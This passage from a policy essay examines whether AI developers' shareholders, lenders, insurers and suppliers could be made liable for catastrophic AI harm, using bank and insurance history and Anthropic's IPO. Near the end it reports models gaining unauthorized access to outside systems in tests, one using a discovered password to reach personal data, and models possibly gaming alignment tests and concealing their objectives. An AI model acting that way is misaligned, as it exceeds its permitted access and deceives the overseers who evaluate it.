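The rule is harder on investors with large stakes, who cannot spread the risk without selling. Hansmann and Kraakman admit that fewer people would want to hold enough of a dangerous company to influence its managers, a loss they expect to be small. *Extended Liability at Early American Banks* offers some reassurance, since it found that shareholdings were more concentrated where shareholders had extra liability. But that liability had a fixed limit, which a large shareholder in a frontier developer would not have.

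### What happened when shareholders were liable

From 1849 until 1931, California made shareholders liable for a company's debts, including contract debts, in proportion to their holdings. Companies with unlimited liability were also common in England before 1855. In 1844 England had nearly a thousand, some with thousands of shareholders. Hansmann and Kraakman conclude that large companies and a market in their shares can survive such rules. But accidents that could bankrupt a public company were rare at the time, so neither example shows whether liability made companies safer.

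American banks provide better evidence. For more than a century, most bank shareholders had double liability. The Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks’ Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability* explains that if a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could have to pay up to another $100. Some states had ordinary limited liability instead, so economists could compare the two.

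Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, studied about 4,200 state-regulated banks during the Great Depression. They compared banks of similar size in neighboring states within the same Federal Reserve district. They also used nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability everywhere, to account for differences in local conditions.

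Banks with limited liability got into trouble 29% more often than banks with double liability, where trouble includes closing, needing a buyer, or having to raise money to replace lost capital. They were 20% more likely to close permanently and 69% more likely to be bought. Double liability brought in money only after a bank had failed, so it could not have kept a bank open by giving it a larger reserve. It may have led shareholders or managers to take fewer risks, or made depositors less likely to panic. The banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash in 1928, so any extra risk must have been in their loans or in gambles they took after the first losses.

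Earlier studies disagree, according to Aldunate and colleagues. Esty (1998) found that limited liability was associated with more volatile assets and share prices among 84 publicly traded banks in California, Illinois and Missouri. Grossman (2001) used statewide figures from 1892 to 1930 and found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, particularly in 1930. Statewide figures cannot separate the effect of a liability rule from the effects of a local crop failure or many small, weak banks, so the comparison of similar neighboring banks deserves more weight.

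Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied the personal liability of bank managers in New England between 1867 and 1880. New marital property laws reduced the liability of bankers who married after the laws took effect, but not of those who had married earlier. Banks run by managers with reduced liability borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of the 1870s. The effects were largest where the manager's liability fell most.

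These bankers ran their banks, and many bank managers and directors in the Depression also owned large stakes, whereas Amazon and Google do not run Anthropic. Double liability also had a known limit, and bank failures were common enough for shareholders to fear them. Shareholders in a frontier developer have never seen a $100 billion AI accident and may treat its probability as zero.

Liability may also matter more for harm to strangers than for losses to depositors. Depositors could watch a bank and withdraw their money, and they may have watched less closely when shareholders had promised to pay. Victims of a cyberattack have no money to withdraw, so they put no such pressure on the developer that shareholder liability could weaken. The bank studies make it plausible that liable owners take fewer risks when they can influence the business, but the studies cannot show how much shareholders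 without votes would do about a danger nobody has experienced.

Under double liability, many bank shareholders received bills during the Depression, when they were already short of money and had played no part in running the banks. Aldunate and colleagues cite the resentment this caused, along with the arrival of deposit insurance, as reasons lawmakers abandoned the rule after 1933. Voters might be just as angry about bills for an AI disaster, and shareholders who expected Congress to cancel the bills would have little reason to worry about them.

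### All shareholders, or only the largest?

Lawmakers could avoid billing millions of small investors by charging only shareholders who own more than a set portion of the company, such as 10%. LoPucki would charge only those who actually controlled the company when it acted wrongfully, whether or not they owned shares. This develops an earlier proposal by the law professor Nina Mendelson, which would have covered shareholders with the capacity to control a company.

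The table applies each rule to three owners of the hypothetical developer, assuming that the founder is the only one who controls it.

| Owner | All shareholders pay pro rata | Only holders above 10% pay pro rata | Only controllers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company with 15% and no votes | $12 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |
| Index fund with 3% | $2.4 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
| Founder with 2% who controls the company | $1.6 billion | Nothing | $80 billion |

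A threshold makes collection much easier but leaves more harm unpaid. If Anthropic caused $1 trillion of harm and could pay $240 billion, Amazon would owe about $111 billion and Google about $102 billion, based on their stakes at the listing. If nobody else held as much as 10%, victims would not receive the remaining $547 billion.

Hansmann and Kraakman object that any threshold is arbitrary and that companies will arrange their ownership to stay below it. They mention a proposal to hold owners liable in companies with up to 25 shareholders, which would lead many companies to have 26. A 10% threshold would have a similar effect. An investor with 10.1% of the hypothetical developer would owe about $8.1 billion after the attack, but could avoid all of it by selling a fiftieth of its stake beforehand. With a 1% yearly chance of an attack, that sale would save it an average of $81 million a year.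 If every shareholder were liable, the same sale would save only $1.6 million a year.

Charging large holders only for the part of their stake above 10% would remove this jump. The 15% holder would then owe $4 billion and would still have a reason to sell down to 10%. An investor that did so might lose access to the developer's executives and so be unable to ask them about safety.

An index fund would have little use for either escape. It has to hold the shares in its index, so it could not sell a developer's shares just because the developer had become dangerous. A pro rata rule would give the fund a reason to use any votes it had to push for more caution. But if the fund in the table had $1 trillion of assets, it could treat a 1% chance of owing $2.4 billion as a small expense.

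Founders present the opposite problem, because they can change a developer's decisions but may not be able to pay. A founder whose wealth is all in the developer's shares would lose it in a catastrophe anyway, so a bill for $1.6 billion or $80 billion would add little incentive to be careful. The OpenAI Foundation would be in a similar position if its stake in OpenAI still made up most of its wealth. Amazon and Google could pay far more, but under LoPucki's rule they would owe nothing as long as they left Anthropic's decisions to others.

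## Insurers as the financiers who agree to pay

A shareholder who owed $12 billion under a pro rata rule would be paying for harm it had never agreed to cover. An insurer agrees to cover harm in return for a premium, and it caps its potential loss in advance. If it sold the hypothetical developer a policy with a $2 billion limit, it would owe only $2 billion after the $100 billion attack.

An insurer can refuse to cover a developer that won't answer its questions, make safeguards a condition of the policy, and inspect before renewing. Lenders and large investors can bargain for similar rights. But shareholders profit when a risky release succeeds, while an insurer gets the same premium however much the model earns. An insurer also has no reason to leave test results unread, because learning about a risk from an inspection doesn't ordinarily raise its policy limit. An investor might leave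 them unread if its liability depended on what it knew.

The cost of an insurer's liability also reaches the company differently from a lender's. In Pitchford's model, a liable lender recovers its costs only when there is no accident, which makes avoiding one less valuable to the owner. A company pays an insurance premium in advance, whatever happens later. (If it has to borrow the money for the premium, Pitchford's problem returns.)

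Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder owes, so a company that doesn't expect to lose in court has little reason to buy it. The Institute for Law & AI's comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) make this point against the suggestion that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the cost of their accidents.

### How insurance can weaken or strengthen care

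A developer with $240 billion could itself pay for the damage from the $100 billion attack, so the $200 million safeguard saves it an average of $500 million a year. If an insurer sold it full cover for a flat $1 billion a year, the insurer would get the benefit of the safeguard and the developer would have no financial reason to install it, a problem known as moral hazard.

The insurer could solve the problem by charging only $500 million if the developer installed the safeguard, or by refusing to cover a developer without it. Either way, it would have to check that the safeguard worked. A deductible, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays first, needs no inspection. If the developer had to pay the first $50 billion, the safeguard would save it $250 million a year, which is still more than the safeguard costs.

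These measures only restore the care the developer would have taken without insurance. Trout asks when insurance can go further and have a net regulatory effect, meaning that the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its policy creates. This is possible only if something had already made the policyholder too careless.

Inability to pay is one such distortion. The developer with only $20 billion leaves out the safeguard because installing it would save the company just $100 million a year. If the law made this developer buy full cover, at a premium that depended on the safeguard, installing it would save $500 million a year, and the developer would do so. Through its premiums, the developer would pay each year for a share of harm that it could never pay for all at once. However, no insurer sells $100 billion of cover, and Trout doubts that insurers can do much about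 this distortion at the largest companies.

Trout expects insurers to help more by reducing other distortions. Developers are racing for market share, their founders may be overconfident, and each has little reason to pay for safety research that also helps its rivals. An insurer doesn't compete with them, and if it covers several developers, it gains from research that makes all of them safer.

Trout has since become a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which specializes in AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring developers to buy it. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) adds that the research was finished before the move and that AIUC did not pay for it.

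### The case that insurers make companies safer, and the case against

Benjamin Franklin helped to found a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752, when its wooden houses burned often. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, credit it with encouraging brick construction, spreading fire-prevention practices and improving firefighters' equipment. (Rajiv Dattani is a co-founder of AIUC and Rune Kvist is its chief executive.)

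The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue collected other examples in 2012. According to Trout, they found insurers enforcing private safety codes, auditing how companies managed risk, paying for safety research and lobbying for stricter regulation. American car insurers, for instance, fund an institute that publishes crash-test ratings. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute rates cars honestly because insurers lose money if its ratings are wrong, and that AI developers should carry liability insurance for the same reason.

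Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz answered in 2022 with examples of insurers' failures, which Trout also summarizes. Some insurers had charged too little in order to win customers, and others had helped policyholders escape liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. Abraham and Schwarcz also observed that an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival, which can charge less because the risk has fallen. But they accept that insurers specializing in one industry can be good at reducing losses.

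Each side can choose examples that support its view, so examples cannot settle how often insurance helps. Studying a line of insurance similar to AI insurance is more useful. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, choose cyber insurance and conclude that it has done little to reduce policyholders' risk in more than two decades.

Cyber insurers began with little data, because companies did not have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. They usually judged a customer's security from a long questionnaire, which could show that the customer used encryption but not whether it had set the encryption up properly. Since they could not measure risk well, they based most premiums on a company's revenue or industry. A company that improved its security therefore often paid the same as before.

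Insurers also learned less from claims than they could have. The lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations sometimes did not want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case it came up in a lawsuit. Brokers and customers also pressed insurers to keep assessments light.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* is more favorable, and credits cyber insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity when logging in) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Insurers can apparently spread a precaution that everyone already recommends, but that helps less with frontier AI, where experts agree on little beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

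### Leaking fuel tanks

Some of the best evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from gas stations. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) studied leaks from underground fuel tanks in Michigan, Illinois and Indiana. Federal rules issued in 1988 required tank owners to have at least $1 million of coverage for cleaning up a leak and compensating neighbors. All three states created public funds to provide it. An owner typically paid $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's condition, and a gasoline tax supplied most of the funds' money.

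By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its gasoline tax and kept its fund, while Michigan made owners buy private insurance from July 1995. Private insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A double-walled tank cost up to $3,000 more but saved over $5,300 in premiums over thirty years, in present value. Another insurer refused to cover a typical tank system from 1975.

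Leaks became rarer in all three states, where owners were replacing old tanks to meet new federal standards. The drop was largest in Michigan.

| State | Cover from mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

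Yin and colleagues estimate that the switch prevented about 3,200 leaks in Michigan over eight years. At an average cleanup cost of $125,000, that saved $400 million. Sites closed at almost the same rate in Michigan as in Illinois, so the number of closures does not explain the difference. Yin and colleagues attribute it to owners closing or replacing their most leak-prone tanks sooner.

That estimate may be too high. It assumes that, without the switch, Michigan would have had the same reduction in leaks per 100 sites as Illinois. But Michigan began with more leaks and slightly older tanks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate would instead have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without the switch, then the switch prevented about 2,000 leaks.

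Privately insured owners also had a reason to hide leaks, because reporting one could raise their premiums by 10% to 20%. Yin and colleagues think few owners hid them. An owner who failed to report a suspected leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day, and regulators required an inspection for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

The study compares insurance priced by risk with nearly free cover from the state. It therefore shows that pricing matters, but not that insured owners are more careful than uninsured ones. The insurers also had an easy job, since they could learn most of what they needed from a tank's age, material and leak history. Nobody has a comparable list of features for assessing the risk of a frontier model.

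Trout groups tank leaks with oil spills as catastrophic pollution, for which insurance seems to work better than for frequent, minor pollution. But Trout defines a catastrophe as causing at least $100 million in damage, and a typical leak costs well under the $1 million that the policies covered. Michigan's experience therefore provides little evidence about accidents larger than the policy limit.

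### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most standard business policies predate the spread of generative AI, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. That is changing, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (September 2026), a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. More than 60 American insurers asked regulators this year for permission to exclude AI, and state insurance commissioners have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that get permission may not use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to apply its exclusion.

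These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI. They could also leave victims of the $100 billion attack with less insurance of their own. However, insurers might struggle to apply the exclusions, because it can be hard to establish whether an attacker used AI to write malicious software (EconoFact, *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?*, 2026).

A few specialist insurers, including AIUC, sell AI cover, but only up to $25 million to $50 million per customer. Frontier developers have somewhat more cover, but even the $300 million reported for OpenAI would pay for only 0.3% of the damage from the $100 billion attack. OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* (Criddle and Harris, 2025).

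Insurers worry most about many losses happening at once. They normally rely on claims being largely independent, so one customer's fire does not mean thousands of others have fires too. But thousands of companies use the same few AI models, and a single flaw could affect all of them. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon says insurers cannot afford a developer's mistake that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

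CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modeled on aviation's reporting system, to give insurers figures on how often AI fails and how much those failures cost. CSIS would also have governments license independent organizations to verify how companies manage AI risk, bring state and federal officials together before the exclusions become entrenched, and have Congress prepare a government backstop for losses too large for private insurers.

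CSIS worries mainly that businesses will stop adopting AI if they cannot insure it, and less that frontier developers will be careless. Developers have so far kept building models with very little insurance. Still, the database and the verifiers would address two of the weaknesses that Schwarcz and Wolff found in cyber insurance. These measures would help more with common failures than with a catastrophe that has never happened, though records of near misses could help with both.

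### Making developers buy cover

Judgment-proof companies have little reason to buy insurance, so a law would have to make them buy it. The law could instead require them to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout, summarizing Shavell's 2005 comparison of the two rules and later work, says that an asset minimum may be better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and that mandatory insurance may be better when it mainly controls how much harm the accident does.

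In the safeguard example, a developer that had to hold at least $50 billion would save $250 million a year by installing the safeguard, and nobody would need to inspect it. Under compulsory full insurance, an insurer that could not see the safeguard would charge the same premium with or without it, so the developer would leave it out. But a $50 billion minimum would exclude every smaller company, however careful, and it would not correct overconfidence, because a founder who thinks an attack is impossible will not spend $200 million to prevent one, whatever the company stands to lose.

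Trout therefore prefers insurance but thinks a badly designed mandate would achieve little. If the law required many companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI accidents, insurers would compete for the business and learn what to charge only as claims came in. They would also exclude catastrophes if the law let them.

The largest companies could meet such a requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. The money at risk would still be the parent's, and no outsider would have to judge whether its models were safe. Criddle and Harris report that OpenAI has discussed setting up a captive, though OpenAI said in October 2025 that it did not have one.

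Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specified catastrophes. Each developer would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from a financially strong insurer, and could not use a captive (an insurer owned by the company it insures). The policy would have to cover failures of critical infrastructure and harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which insurers usually exclude.

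Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout expects the market to fail at limits well below $2 billion, probably not much above $500 million. If no insurer sold the cover, the mandate would halt frontier development. Trout does not want that, though some people worried about catastrophe might.

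To prevent this, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they refused, the government would force insurance companies to provide the cover jointly. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance.

### Whether anyone can price the risk

Cyber insurers have usually charged enough to cover their losses. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $3 billion of insured damage, yet claims that year came to only 32.4% of premiums. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers can price a danger they know about but cannot measure precisely. Dangers they have not thought of can ruin them. Life insurers had planned for a rise in deaths before the Covid pandemic and coped fairly well when it came, while business interruption insurers had not expected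 to pay for lockdowns and lost heavily.

The surge in cyber claims around 2020 is harder to interpret. Schwarcz and Wolff report that insurers failed to foresee a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data until the victim pays, and then doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Trout attributes the surge to the pandemic and notes that premiums and losses later returned to their earlier levels. Both may be right, but either way insurers misjudged a risk they had covered for years.

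An insurer can also be profitable without knowing which of its customers are careless. Suppose two developers of the same size each pay $20 million for $2 billion of cover, although an attack is twice as likely at one as at the other. The insurer may earn enough overall, but the riskier developer would not lower its premium by becoming safer.

Trout concedes that insurers may be unable to price each developer's risk accurately, but argues that crude premiums would still help. Premiums that rose with the scale of a developer's operations would make expansion more expensive and might slow a company that was growing too fast. They would not affect whether the developer installs the safeguard, however. Insurers could also require specific protections without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. But they would have to choose the right ones, and a frontier developer may release several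 new models before its policy comes up for renewal.

### Whether a mutual would protect its members

Trout argues that mutual insurers have the best record of preventing losses, because their policyholders gain directly from fewer claims and know the business well. Developers could lend their engineers to a mutual, giving it expertise that ordinary insurers lack. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes such an insurer for frontier AI. It would enforce standards, and its members would review each other's incidents and share the cost of safety research.

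A mutual with so few members would offer limited financial protection. Suppose five developers each have $2 billion of cover and pay annual premiums of 6% to 10% of that amount. The mutual collects $600 million to $1 billion a year, so it needs two to three years' premiums to pay one full claim. If an accident came sooner, the members would have to contribute more or the mutual would have to borrow. A $2 billion claim split equally costs each member $400 million. But if attackers found a way around safeguards that all five used, every member might have a $2 billion claim, and each would in effect pay its own.

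Anthropic does not need this protection, because it could pay $2 billion from its own cash. The protection would be more useful to a smaller developer, and the public would benefit mainly from the oversight.

Sharing losses can also make members less careful. A precaution that halves a 1% yearly chance of a $2 billion claim saves an uninsured developer $10 million a year on average. In the five-member mutual, it would save that developer only $2 million, and the other four would share the remaining $8 million. The other members would have a reason to inspect the developer and demand the precaution, but the developer might not want to show its models to competitors. Large American law firms have shared mutual insurers while competing for clients, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), but frontier developers may have more valuable secrets to protect.

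A mutual might protect its members from lawsuits better than it protects the public from accidents. Because courts judge negligence partly by industry practice, an insurer that covered the whole industry could lower its costs by keeping safety standards modest. Trout warns that such an insurer might avoid safety research or even oppose members that wanted to do more.

For this reason, Trout would pair the mutual with strict liability, under which a developer is liable whether or not it met the industry's standard. Shavell showed that an uninsured party that can't pay full damages has more reason to take care under negligence than under strict liability, so the better rule may depend on whether the mutual works.

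A frank report from an incident review would help the other members avoid the same mistake, but victims' lawyers would want to read it too. A developer's own lawyers would probably advise saying as little as possible unless the law kept such reports out of court. Schwarcz and Wolff describe the same problem in cyber insurance.

### Harm above the policy limit

An insurer with a $2 billion limit loses the same amount whether an attack does $2 billion or $100 billion of damage. Insurance therefore does not remove the judgment-proof problem for the largest accidents, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out. The table shows how much an insurer would save by requiring the $200 million safeguard, which halves the 1% yearly chance of the $100 billion attack.

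| Policy limit | Insurer's expected loss each year without the safeguard | What the safeguard saves the insurer each year |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million (reported for OpenAI) | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| $2 billion (Trout's suggested minimum) | $20 million | $10 million |
| $20 billion (Trout's ceiling for commercial insurance) | $200 million | $100 million |
| $100 billion (not available) | $1 billion | $500 million |

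The developer with $20 billion of its own saves another $100 million a year. With a $2 billion policy, it and its insurer would together save $110 million, still less than the safeguard costs. With a $20 billion policy, they would only break even.

Trout thinks a sufficiently high limit would do little harm, because neither developers nor insurers would take much more care if they stood to lose even more. This is plausible for precautions that prevent both medium-sized and very large accidents, but less so for expensive precautions that matter only in the worst cases.

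The limit also matters more to some insurers than to others. A $2 billion claim could bankrupt a newly formed mutual, so it may demand precautions that cost more than they save on average. A large commercial insurer could survive the claim. If the developer refused to install the safeguard, this insurer could cover the extra risk by adding $10 million to the premium, which would cost the developer less than the safeguard.

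## Would AI financiers monitor safety or only charge more

An insurer that adds $10 million to a premium instead of demanding a $200 million safeguard has charged for a danger without reducing it. Shareholders, lenders and suppliers might do the same if the law made them liable for unpaid harm. For such a law to make developers more careful, five things have to be true of these financiers:

1. They have enough money at stake to care about the bill.
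2. They can tell how safe a developer is.
3. They can get the developer to change its conduct.
4. They cannot easily avoid the rule.
5. They charge careful developers less than careless ones.

If a financier has money and cannot avoid the rule, but knows little and has no influence, it will demand a higher return and leave safety to the developer.

### How large the bill would be

Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing an accident that leaves $100 billion unpaid. If its financiers were liable for that amount, they would pay an average of $500 million a year. Anthropic, for example, raised $65 billion in a round that valued it at about $965 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Confidential S-1 for Potential 2026 IPO* (2026). If only the investors in that round were liable, the average annual cost would be 0.77% of the money they invested. If all shareholders were liable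 in proportion to their stakes, it would be 0.05% of the company's value.

| Unpaid harm | Average bill per year | As a share of the $65 billion round | As a share of the $965 billion company |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 million | 0.77% | 0.05% |
| $1 trillion | $5 billion | 7.7% | 0.5% |

In *Anthropic*, an analysis for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) assumed that Anthropic's shareholders wanted a return of 12% a year. Sharing the $500 million among all of them would raise that to about 12.05%. If the bill grew by 3% a year, the long-run growth rate that Rolfes used, it would lower the company's value by about $5.6 billion, or 0.6%. That would be an even smaller share of the listing's $1.5 trillion valuation. Rolfes's estimates of the company's value ranged from $180 billion to $1.65 trillion, depending mainly on revenue and profit margins, so investors might hardly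 notice the difference.

The cost would matter more to a single liable creditor. If Broadcom alone had to cover the $500 million, it would need to charge about 1.2 percentage points on top of the 9% interest on its $42 billion of notes.

Shareholders already stand to lose the value of their shares. A $100 billion liability bill would add only a fifteenth to that loss at Anthropic, but at a start-up worth $20 billion it would be five times the loss. Liability therefore adds most to shareholders' incentives at developers that are small relative to the harm they could do.

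Liability would also change incentives more for secured lenders, who can recover much of their money by selling the chips and so currently have little reason to think about accidents.

Most of the largest shareholders could pay. Based on their stakes at the listing, Amazon would owe $14.6 billion of the $100 billion and Google $13.4 billion. If OpenAI caused the accident, SoftBank would owe about $13 billion. That might strain SoftBank, which sold bonds to make its last $10 billion payment for OpenAI shares.

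Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its listing for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Someone who bought $10,000 of these shares would owe about $667. Investors could afford that, but it is too little to make it worth their while to investigate how Anthropic tests its models.

### What investors can find out

Public shareholders get plenty of warnings. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, one model used a password it had discovered to get administrator access and reached someone's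 personal information. Investors can learn from these disclosures what can go wrong, but they would also need to know how likely a catastrophe is and whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

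This kind of access can expose a weak argument. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read, where it called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

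METR measured how quickly the models were improving and judged their risk to be low, but a liable investor setting a price would need to know whether "low" means one chance in 100 or one in 10,000. Much of the evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The science may not yet allow anyone to do better. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of alignment (how reliably a model pursues the goals its developer intends), but models may have learned in training to game those tests. Anthropic tells investors that its ability to measure alignment "may decline" as models get better at concealing their objectives (Nolan,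 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

Investors could check simpler things, such as whether a developer has installed a particular safeguard or had outsiders test its security, but a regulator could check those too.

Developers also have good reasons to limit investors' role in monitoring safety. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. It would be very unlikely to give the same evidence to Google, an investor that builds competing models. Anthropic also thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, so its investors would have to rely on outside evaluators.

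The stock market listing creates another difficulty, because American securities law restricts companies from giving important news to selected shareholders, and a shareholder who receives it in confidence generally cannot trade on it. An investor that learned of an alarming test result this way could not protect itself by selling and would have to persuade the developer to act.

### Whether careful developers would pay less

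Suppose again that the developer has $20 billion, and that an attack would do $120 billion of damage, leaving $100 billion unpaid. Investors who can see whether the $200 million safeguard is in place will charge $1 billion a year without it and $500 million with it. If they cannot see this and believe that half of all developers have the safeguard, they will charge everyone $750 million, so installing it will not reduce what the developer is charged.

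An imperfect audit adds some incentive to install the safeguard, but it may not add enough. Suppose an auditor correctly judges whether the safeguard is in place 70% of the time. Investors would charge $650 million after a good report and $850 million after a bad one. Because a developer with the safeguard sometimes gets a bad report, and one without it sometimes gets a good one, installing it lowers the average charge by only $80 million. The developer saves another $100 million on its own liability, but the total of $180 million is less than the safeguard costs. With an auditor who is right 90% of the time, the average charge falls by $320 million and the developer installs the safeguard.

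Share prices may also respond to safety news in the wrong direction. METR published its findings on 5 November, and two weeks later Anthropic sold its shares above its expected price range, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Many things affect the price of a new share, but investors may well have taken faster progress as a sign of higher profits.

Loan contracts can penalize specific conduct without anyone estimating a probability. If Anthropic issued all $42 billion of Broadcom's notes during a breach period, the higher rate would cost it about $1.7 billion more a year. A liable lender could do the same for safety, for example by charging the higher rate if a developer released a model before completing an agreed test, though someone would still have to choose a test that measured something important.

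### Who can make a developer change course

Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' 50.1% of the votes also decides the election of the directors that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The public's votes can matter if most of the founders cannot agree how to vote, because the founders' votes then follow the split among public shareholders. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares gain votes if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so a liability rule that pushed Amazon to sell to such a buyer would give the buyer votes, though never enough to outvote the founders.

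The Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's legal form already let directors weigh the public interest against profit. But it did not make them accountable to the public, and the Trust was meant to correct that, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees can also receive advance notice of some important board decisions, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

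The four current trustees are a health-charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former Federal Reserve chairman and a physicist. Mowshowitz considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so a rule that made people liable for their financial stakes would cost them nothing. This arrangement protects the board from shareholders who would sacrifice safety for profit, but it would also protect the board from shareholders who wanted more caution because they were liable.

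The founders have both voting power and a financial stake. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and would owe about $1.3 billion of the $100 billion under a pro rata rule. But all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and a founder who gave away 98% could keep the same say over the controlling vote while owing only about $27 million.

The OpenAI Foundation can influence OpenAI far more than Amazon or Google can influence Anthropic, and its charitable purpose gives it a reason to look into safety even without liability. Microsoft has more money to lose, and if the allegations by Suzanne Adams's estate are true, it has had a say over releases.

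Companies that supply computing power may have more influence than shareholders. SpaceX rents Anthropic a large cluster of chips for $1.25 billion a month. The contract runs until May 2029, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice. Rolfes estimated that an emergency move elsewhere would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. If SpaceX threatened to end the contract, Anthropic would gladly buy a $200 million safeguard to keep it. Anthropic also warns that failing to meet some of its obligations could put it in default on others, which could force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computing power. A safety condition in one of these contracts could therefore be very effective.

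However, the supplier has to be willing to enforce a safety demand. If SpaceX ended its contract with Anthropic, it would lose $15 billion a year unless it found another customer. Even if SpaceX were liable for the entire $100 billion in harm, halving a 1% annual risk would save it only $500 million a year on average. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic, so Anthropic would suspect that any safety demand was an attempt to slow it down. Anthropic would be more likely to believe a threat of a smaller penalty, such as a higher price for computing.

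### Ways around the rule

A law that covered only shareholders and lenders would miss much of the industry's financing. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. capefearadvisors lists one deal for a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky. A landlord that builds a data centre and waits twenty years to earn its money back is financing the tenant much as a bank would. Developers could lease even more if the law exempted landlords, but covering them would make companies liable that know about power lines and cooling but nothing about models.

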